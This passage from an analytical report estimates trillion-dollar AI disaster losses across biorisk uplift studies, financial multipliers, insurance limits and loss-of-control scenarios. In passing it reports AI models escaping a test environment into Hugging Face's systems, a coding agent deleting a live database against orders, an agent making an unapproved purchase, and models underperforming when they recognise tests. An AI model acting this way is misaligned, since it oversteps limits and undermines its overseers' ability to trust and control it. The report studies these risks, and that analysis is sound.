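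The losses could also be far larger than COVID-19's. Stix and colleagues include pandemics among their loss-of-control scenarios, with estimates of $14.4 trillion and $120 trillion.

### Where AI could help and where it can't

A deliberate pandemic requires a chain of steps, and an attack fails if any of the early ones fails.

| Link | What AI might change | What stays physical or human |
|---|---|---|
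| Intent | Might persuade somebody that an attack is feasible | A person, group or state has to want it |
| Knowledge | Can explain, plan and correct mistakes | Some skills come only with practice |
| Materials | Probably little | Suppliers, money and checks on customers |
| Production | Can advise when work goes wrong | Equipment, hands and time |
| Release | Probably little | People have to carry it out |
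| Spread | Might matter if AI helped to design something new | Biology, travel and immunity |
| Response | Can help defenders detect an outbreak and develop vaccines | Trials, factories and public cooperation |

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) gives some evidence on intent. It cites five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking the company's model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five cases don't show how common such requests are, and a person may hide a location just to get around a company's regional restrictions. States are a more serious worry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites the American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably keep active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states already have laboratories and trained staff, though a state also has to fear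 that a pandemic would reach its own people.

How much AI raises the total risk depends on which step was holding attackers back. Suppose a hypothetical group has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge right and a 2% chance of managing everything else, so its overall chance of success is 0.2%. AI advice that raised the 10% to 40% would raise the overall chance fourfold, to 0.8%. A group with an experienced biologist might start at 80%, which gives 1.6% overall, and even perfect advice could raise that only to 2%. In this example, AI adds more risk from the group that was less dangerous to begin with. The result changes if AI also helps with production, or if easier access to knowledge leads more people to try.

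AI could also reduce the damage after a pathogen is released. At COVID-19's average rate of loss, a vaccine that arrived four months sooner would save about a trillion dollars, and more if those four months came early in the pandemic. But using AI to design a vaccine in a day would not shorten the trials or the time needed to build factories.

### Trials with novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra help people get from AI beyond what they could find on the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of uplift in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned one group to use only the internet and the other to also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and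 OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a dangerous virus but used a harmless one. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It did seem to help with parts of the work, as the AI group did better in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Participants with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks went by, and both groups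 named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The novices also had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the completion rates are weak evidence of what someone could do alone at home.

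The same generation of models made a large difference on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and switched between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training, and most did one long programming task either with or without AI.

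| Test | Participants | With AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (range 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. Surprisingly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. People evidently made the results worse, but they may learn to use the models better.

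### Was it the hands or the advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the results of these trials are only partly due to AI supplying knowledge but not practical laboratory skills. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the AI group in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

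Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one task in which participants had to request materials on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made manual work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

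This is good evidence that a new trial would find more uplift, though 41% is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. The whole job would still be hard. If a project had three steps and 41% of people succeeded at each, only about 7% would complete all three. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with current models to show how often people would still fail.

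### The case that physical barriers will hold

Sceptics can point to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed even though it had money, premises and trained scientists. Much of what makes laboratory work succeed is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. A chatbot can't give someone hands-on experience or supply restricted materials.

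Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers can take years, but people can learn many routine techniques in weeks. Basic competence is not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, conclude that security planners risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

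The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to each side. One routine skill was much easier than experts had expected, and more than half of the internet-only group mastered it without a teacher. Yet only about one person in 17 completed the core sequence during eight weeks in a stocked laboratory. Inexperience therefore seems to be a real barrier for a complete beginner acting alone, but a weak one for a small group that includes a biology graduate. Such a graduate may also get more out of AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better than novices.

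The materials barrier has been tested less than laboratory skill. The two trials left it out, so they don't show that AI overcomes it. They also don't show that it would stop a determined group, which is one reason supplier checks matter.

Another objection is that many warnings about AI and biology rest on question-answering scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, while human experts score about 22%. The sceptics are right that such a score doesn't show that a beginner with the same model could do the work, and the paper calls the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous and uneven. It also notes that a model that recognises a test may perform below its real ability, which would make low scores less reassuring.

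Small trials without a laboratory have the same weakness. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model was better than an existing one, Kimi K3, at helping a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial could not measure manual skill, access to materials or whether any plan would work. Comparing a new model with its rivals has another drawback, because each release can look only slightly more helpful than the last while the help available to everyone keeps growing.

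### What developers now report

AI companies test their strongest models before release, and their conclusions have become more worrying. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

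Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, points out that this verdict depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat, which is a problem when new models arrive every few months (Mythos 5.2 followed in November).

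Passing the lower threshold is serious, but it doesn't mean the model could help start a pandemic. Some known biological weapons, such as anthrax, don't spread from person to person, and an attack with one would be unlikely to cause a trillion dollars in damage unless most of it came from panic. New pathogens are the larger worry. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses and calls for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Those scientists had expertise and laboratories, so their work is better evidence of what AI can do for specialists than for amateurs.

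The assessments describe what models can do without safeguards, but ordinary users get models with safeguards. Those safeguards used to be weak. In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from 2025 models. Companies have since become stricter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). As with hacking, these measures don't restrain models that people can download.

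### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Among the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

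If 1.5% a year is right, the chance over five years is about 7.3%, compared with 1.5% at the lower rate, and AI would be responsible for four fifths of such epidemics. Lloyd's puts the chance of its trillion-dollar attack on payments at 3.94% over the same period, so on these figures the pandemic looks somewhat more likely to come first. But the comparison is shaky, because Lloyd's figure dates from 2023 and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people in poor countries might cause well under a trillion dollars in damage.

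The 1.5% figure may be too high. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core sequence, against 12% without it. Both predictions were far too high, and the expected advantage from AI didn't appear. People who overestimate novices' success in a laboratory may well overestimate attackers' success too.

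Other forecasts are also much lower. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of any AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. At 1.5% a year, the risk from epidemics alone would pass 0.3% in about ten weeks. The most likely explanation is that "catastrophe" in the lower forecast means something far worse than 100,000 deaths. If so, that forecast has little bearing on an outbreak that costs just over a trillion dollars.

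The Forecasting Research Institute now also has AI models forecast such risks every week, including biological ones. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that the best models are nearly as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. That makes them useful for tracking how the risk changes as new AI models appear. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the absolute size of the risk, because no AI-enabled pandemic has happened yet to check forecasts against.

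## How losses spread through finance and insurance

A pandemic could cost a trillion dollars in deaths alone. Most other AI disasters would start much smaller and would reach a trillion only if the economy's reaction multiplied the damage:

total loss = direct loss × multiplier

The multiplier is the total loss divided by the direct loss, so a multiplier of 1 means the direct loss is the whole loss. With a multiplier of 4, an event that does $250 billion of direct damage causes a total loss of $1 trillion.

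Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, reduce American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. The GDP loss would then be at least 20 times the direct damage, or 30 times if "several" means three. A multiple of ten would be enough to bring the loss to about $1 trillion.

### From a hundred billion to a trillion

Suppose that a flawed update to an AI model makes AI agents at thousands of American firms delete records and pay the wrong people for nine days. The direct loss is $100 billion. (This case is invented.)

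The loss first grows because business is interrupted. Firms that have lost their records can't bill customers or order stock, so their suppliers lose sales even when the suppliers' own systems work. Businesses recover part of this loss later, when they catch up on delayed orders.

Fear then spreads the loss to firms that never used the faulty model. Patients might avoid any hospital that uses AI to sort emergency cases, and companies might stop hiring until they know what went wrong. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, a "fear factor" in consumers' behaviour caused most of the economic loss, according to research that Trout and colleagues cite.

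Lenders cut back on credit when they doubt who can repay them. Borrowers who can't get new loans sell what they own, prices fall, and the collateral behind other loans loses value. This happened in the 2008 crisis, when falling prices forced banks to sell assets, which pushed prices down further and made credit scarcer. Data centres could be a weak point in an AI crisis, because companies have borrowed to build them, and a lender who seizes AI chips during a panic may find few buyers.

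Insurers may also withdraw cover. After 9/11, many excluded terrorism from their policies. Bank loans often required that cover, so large building projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes two cases from shipping. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, and shipowners stayed away. The 2012 case is better evidence that losing insurance can reduce trade, because in 2026 missiles and mines were reason enough not to sail. Companies using uninsured AI face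 no equivalent of the port requirement, but many business customers refuse suppliers who can't prove they have insurance.

Firms may then stop using AI, or at least stop adopting more of it. The possible size of this loss follows roughly from an IMF estimate, which Trout and colleagues use, that AI will raise American GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. If the gain arrives evenly, and GDP starts at $30 trillion and otherwise grows by 2% a year, a pause that begins today would have these costs:

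| Length of the pause in AI adoption | US output lost over five years |
|---|---|
| Six months | $430 billion |
| One year | $860 billion |
| Two years | $1.6 trillion |
| Five years | $2.6 trillion |

These sums assume firms keep using the AI they already have. They would be larger if firms switched it off, or if the expected gains from AI are now bigger than the IMF's 2025 estimate, which seems likely.

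The government can reduce total losses with emergency loans and guarantees that keep sound firms in business. It can also add to them with a hasty order to stop using a model, which could shut down thousands of businesses that had no problem with it. Such an order is plausible, since the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

| Step | Loss added over five years | Running total |
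|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Interrupted business | $150 billion | $250 billion |
| Fear | $100 billion | $350 billion |
| Tighter credit | $200 billion | $550 billion |
| Withdrawn insurance | $100 billion | $650 billion |
| Six-month pause in AI adoption | $430 billion | $1.08 trillion |
| Emergency policy | between −$200 billion and +$200 billion | $0.88 to $1.28 trillion |

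All the amounts except the cost of the pause are invented. They probably overlap too, since a firm that drops AI because it can't get insurance would be counted in two rows. Still, the total reaches a trillion dollars even though no single step is extreme, and good emergency policy is enough to bring it back below that.

### What the multiplier has been in the past

Trout and colleagues draw their main lesson from 9/11. In 2026 dollars, they put the loss of life at $14 billion, the loss of property at $42 billion, and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion. Dividing the total by the $56 billion in lost life and property gives a multiplier of about 2.7.

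The multiplier is even lower with a higher value per death. Counting nearly 3,000 deaths as a $14 billion loss values each at less than $5 million. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the deaths come to about $42 billion. That raises the direct loss to $84 billion and the total to $178 billion, and lowers the multiplier to 2.1.

Including the wars that followed 9/11 would push the multiplier above 140. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that they had cost the United States about $8 trillion. Economists usually, and reasonably, leave them out because governments chose to fight them. But an AI disaster that one country blamed on another could raise the same question of whether to count a war, and the war would then matter far more than the original damage.

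| Event | Direct or initial loss | Total loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 attacks | $56 billion | $150 billion | 2.7 |
| COVID-19, United States only | over $10 trillion | $20 trillion | at most 2 |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | $250 billion | $4.7 trillion | 19 |
| AI disaster, as Trout and colleagues imagine it | $100 billion | $2 trillion or more | 20 or more |

The COVID-19 figures also come from Trout and colleagues. The 2008 figures come from *The Crisis* (2009), in which Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, compared the initial losses on risky American mortgages with the expected loss of world output. The table omits the Lloyd's payments scenario because its published results include lost output but no separate direct loss.

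The 2008 banking crisis had a multiplier near 20. Banks had borrowed heavily against mortgages and didn't know which other banks were about to fail, so they stopped lending to each other. The 9/11 attacks, by contrast, left the banks largely sound. An AI disaster would probably have to seriously damage the banks, or whoever has financed the AI boom, for its multiplier to come close to 20.

Multipliers are also unreliable for small events. The multiplier for the 2003 SARS outbreak is 3.6 if each death is valued at $14.2 million, but 26 if each is valued at $2 million. A high multiplier can mean only that the direct loss was small or was given a low value, so a multiplier from a small event does not reliably apply to $100 billion of damage.

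### Could an AI disaster reach 20?

The first argument for a high multiplier is that a few companies supply most of the AI that businesses use. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Nervous customers could avoid aeroplanes and tall buildings after 9/11, but a failure at one of the three model providers might make them distrust every business that uses AI, which by then could be most businesses.

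The economy also depends on AI investment. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that this spending added more than one percentage point to American growth in 2025, and that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT came out. Falling share prices cause damage indirectly, by leading shareholders to spend less. If households cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth they lost, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would reduce spending by $300 billion a year.

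However, the 9/11 multiplier of 2.7 already includes the effects of frightened consumers, withdrawn insurance and halted building projects, the same mechanisms that are supposed to produce a multiplier of 20 for AI. The recovery would probably have been considerably worse if the government hadn't intervened quickly in 2001, as Trout and colleagues could reply, but a government would intervene after an AI disaster too.

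The evidence cited for losses in the trillions comes from two cyber stress tests by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, from 2014 and 2015. The later one, *Business Blackout*, written with Lloyd's, estimates that a hypothetical attack on the American power grid would cost the American economy $243 billion, or just over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. That supports a loss of about $1 trillion, but hardly one of several trillion. Both tests are also too old to include a collapse in AI adoption, the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

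Concentration is less dangerous than the 80% figure suggests. If the three providers had equal shares, a failure at one of them would hit about 27% of deployments. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a second provider on standby. If half of the affected firms could switch at once, about 13% of deployments would stay down. Repairs are often quick as well. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew it within a week. Backups help less when all providers share a flaw, such as a weakness in a protocol that nearly every agent uses. So far, researchers have demonstrated such attacks only on a small scale.

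Smaller incidents haven't frightened customers away either. Companies kept buying AI after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is weak evidence about how customers would react to a $100 billion disaster, but it suggests that bad publicity alone won't stop adoption.

The estimated cost of a pause also weakens the claim. On the IMF's figure, stopping AI adoption completely for five years would cost the United States $2.6 trillion. A one-year pause, which seems easier to imagine, would cost about a third as much. Trout and colleagues cite the retreat from nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima as a precedent for a much longer pause. But electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead at little disadvantage to themselves, whereas a firm that gave up AI for a decade would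 have to compete with foreign firms that hadn't.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit if they thought the danger of being unprepared was large. The many co-authors include academics and insurers, but being listed does not mean that a co-author endorses every claim. The company's interest does not make the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to want the calculation behind it, and Trout and colleagues do not provide one for the estimate in the trillions. They do show how they calculated a smaller estimate, that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output over a decade by slowing AI adoption. That figure depends on an assumed change of 0.08 in an IMF score for how ready the country is for AI.

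Several trillion dollars therefore looks like a possible worst case but a poor central estimate. With a multiplier like that of 9/11, an AI disaster would have to cause about $370 billion of direct damage, 37 times the damage from NotPetya, to cost a trillion dollars in total. With a multiplier of ten, it would have to cause $100 billion, still ten times the damage from NotPetya.

### When the trouble starts in the markets

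An AI disaster could also begin in finance. If many investment funds use the same AI model, they may interpret news the same way and sell at the same time. Suppose each of 20 funds has a 5% chance of deciding to sell on a given day. If they decide independently, an average of one fund sells per day, and all 20 practically never sell together. If they all follow the same model, all 20 sell on 5% of days and none sell on the rest. The average amount of selling is the same, but there may be no buyers when all the funds sell at once.

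Automated trading has caused sudden crashes before. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% during the day, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. Most of that value returned within the hour, and hardly anybody lost a job. To do lasting damage, a crash has to last longer than the error that started it, for instance by bankrupting funds that had borrowed to buy shares, so that their lenders lose money and refuse credit to ordinary firms. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading after large falls to interrupt this process. Trout and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for populations of AI agents, to slow or isolate the agents when they start behaving strangely as a group. Research on these group failures is at an early stage, and Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world work on them full-time.

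Financial professionals are becoming more worried about AI. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that 50% of the market contacts in a Federal Reserve survey in spring 2026 named AI as a risk to US financial stability, up from 30% six months earlier, which is less than the doubling in the headline. The survey covered only about 20 people, so the increase amounts to roughly four people, and geopolitical tension and an oil shock still ranked higher. Respondents also meant several different dangers, including high share prices, borrowing to build data centres, and cyberattacks, and of these only cyberattacks would require an AI system to do something harmful.

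### A crash in AI investment is something else

The AI boom could end badly without any AI disaster if investors decide that the profits will never justify the spending. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it driven by AI. Halving that for three years would remove $1.1 trillion of spending. Output would fall by less at first, because some of the money buys imported equipment and some of the builders would find other work, but a credit squeeze could then increase the loss.

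A slump of that kind could easily cost more than a trillion dollars, but it wouldn't be an AI-caused catastrophe in the sense used here, though people would surely call it an AI crash. Neither an AI system's actions nor anyone's use of one would have contributed to the harm. Similarly, the fortunes that railway investors lost in bad years in the nineteenth century aren't classed with train accidents.

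Trout and colleagues list three things that might set off such a crash: a catastrophic AI failure, a regulatory shock, and disappointing returns. The losses would be part of an AI disaster only if an AI failure set off the crash, and even then perhaps not all of them would be. Suppose a failed AI system sets off a $2 trillion slump, but the boom was so fragile that it would have collapsed a year later anyway. The failure brought the slump forward and may have made it deeper, so it is responsible only for the difference in losses between the two slumps, which could be far below a trillion dollars. Nobody could measure that difference confidently. The more fragile the boom is, the less of its collapse we can blame on the AI failure, so the boom is a poor argument for a high multiplier.

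### Why insurers can't cover it

A company that receives its insurance payout quickly can rebuild and repay its loans, even though the payout doesn't reduce the direct loss. The multiplier therefore depends partly on who can pay for the damage.

Insurers can handle many large losses if the losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of AI. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $1.3 billion, so an insurer can hold roughly that much in reserve. If all the firms depend on one model that has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $1 billion, but the insurer owes $100 billion in a year when the model fails. It would need about 77 times as much in reserve, and its customers would have to pay for holding that money.

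Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that. Current policies have much lower limits. CSIS puts the limits of specialised AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI's total cover at a reported figure of about $300 million. S&P Global expects limited capacity to keep insurers from fully covering even the largest data centres themselves.

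Many insurers are removing AI from their ordinary policies. In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" coverage, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such requests by the subsidiaries of large insurers. The think tank also cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria of insurability outright, because insurers can't bound the largest possible loss, estimate how often losses will happen, or see how their customers use the technology.

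Cyber insurance had a similar early history. EconoFact notes that insurers lacked reliable records of past losses and often needed intrusive access to a firm's systems to judge its risk. According to Semafor, they lost heavily in the 2010s before they raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better models. AI insurers may learn in the same way, although CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

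Exclusions probably affect the multiplier in two opposite ways. Firms that lose their cover today have time to adjust, so a later disaster would cause less of a sudden withdrawal of cover like the one after 9/11. But these firms would have to bear the loss themselves, and more of them would default on their loans. Which effect is larger depends on how many firms respond to an exclusion by using AI more carefully and how many carry on as before without insurance.

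### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" either.

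Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is not a forecast, and the quoted passages give no probability or dollar amount. Two other disclosures concern money that Anthropic already owes or might owe. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit. Anthropic can keep those promises only if it has the money to pay. EconoTimes reports that it had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A year of revenue at that rate would cover about 3% of a trillion dollars, even if the company had no other expenses.

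### Mutual insurers, bonds and a federal backstop

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI companies could own a mutual insurer that covers each of them against catastrophes. American nuclear power companies have had one since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each owner pays for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to inspect the others and share data about near misses. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with helping to reduce serious nuclear incidents. An AI mutual might work well as a form of safety regulation, but it would be an unreliable source of money because there are only a few leading AI companies, and a disaster at one would probably cut the value of all of them just when they had to pay.

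Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a disaster that meets the bond's definition happens, the trust uses their money to pay claims; otherwise they get it back. The full amount has to be in the trust from the start, which makes the bonds safe but expensive. They provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Some researchers hope to learn from the bonds' prices how high investors think the risk of an AI catastrophe is, but investors who know much less than the AI companies may simply demand high interest to make up for what they don't know.

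CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme for sharing AI losses that strike many firms at once, and to introduce it in stages. The scheme would resemble the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into three layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

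| Possible source of money | Amount | Share of a trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | 0.03% |
| First nuclear layer (insurers) | $500 million | 0.05% |
| Second nuclear layer (the industry) | $13 billion | 1.3% |
| Most that private insurers might cover, by Trout and colleagues' estimate | $50 billion | 5% |

If an AI scheme had layers of the same size as the nuclear one, the government would pay nearly 99% of a trillion-dollar loss. AI companies could afford a larger second layer than power companies can, but even a $200 billion layer would leave taxpayers with about four fifths of the bill. In practice taxpayers already carry much of this risk, since no government would leave a wrecked payment system or power grid unrepaired. A formal backstop would add a commitment made in advance, so banks could keep lending after a disaster because they would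 know that cover was still available. Such a commitment is the most direct way to reduce the part of the multiplier that withdrawn insurance causes.

A backstop can also increase the direct loss, because companies that expect the government to pay have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. It would help to charge AI companies for the protection and to make them meet security requirements to get it. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a little money so far. To set a fair charge for AI, the government would need an estimate of the losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes having insurers price imagined AI disasters, as they already do for terrorist attacks.

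## Loss-of-control scenarios priced by historical comparison

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of twelve imagined disasters in which people lose control of an AI system. Nothing like this has happened on a large scale, so they took each cost from a similar past event or an existing study. For example, they used the cost of COVID-19 for a scenario in which terrorists release a plague with an AI system's help, and the cost of a hurricane for one in which a security program paralyses the United States. Ten of the twelve estimates exceed a trillion dollars.

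Anyone can check the arithmetic behind these estimates, which is an advantage over a model that only an insurer can run. But the estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of historical comparison, and for some scenarios another reasonable choice changes the result about tenfold.

### When control counts as lost

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both definitions, which cover very different events. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing. That could count as loss of control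 under the Code but not under the report, because people regained control easily. The same is true of OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking after a journalist told it to find cheap ones.

According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report changed its definition of loss of control to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper adopts this definition because it excludes minor failures. The term is still disputed, and an AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date".

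People can also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control even if no AI gains it, so researchers should study what humans can no longer do rather than what AI can do.

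Stix and colleagues address the disagreement by dividing loss of control into degrees, based on an event's severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event harms and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to stop.

| Degree | Meaning | Range in dollars | Priced scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | $1.4 billion up to the price of extinction | 8 |
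| Strict loss of control | Greatest possible damage, permanent | The price of extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion is an American government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, calls the degrees approximate. The top of the bounded range is nearly 400,000 times the bottom, so classifying an event as "bounded" gives almost no indication of whether it would cost a trillion dollars.

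A bigger problem is that the study has no separate measure of persistence. Stix and colleagues score both qualities from 0 to 100, using the same estimate of cost for each:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, one dollar scores 0, a trillion dollars scores 81, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. Each scenario gets the same score on both axes, so all twelve lie on a diagonal line. The chart therefore can't show a disaster that costs little but is very hard to stop, or one that costs a lot but is soon over. Stix and colleagues concede that the two qualities don't always match in economic terms, but believe they nearly do for these scenarios. That seems doubtful for at least one of them, an email assistant that slowly makes people anxious. Nobody notices the pattern for years, yet its persistence score is 66, hardly more than the 64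 for a theft.

It is also unclear how to classify a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that permanent loss of control might marginalise humanity forever without causing extinction. That outcome isn't bounded, because nobody can contain it, but it doesn't match the four "strict" scenarios either. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

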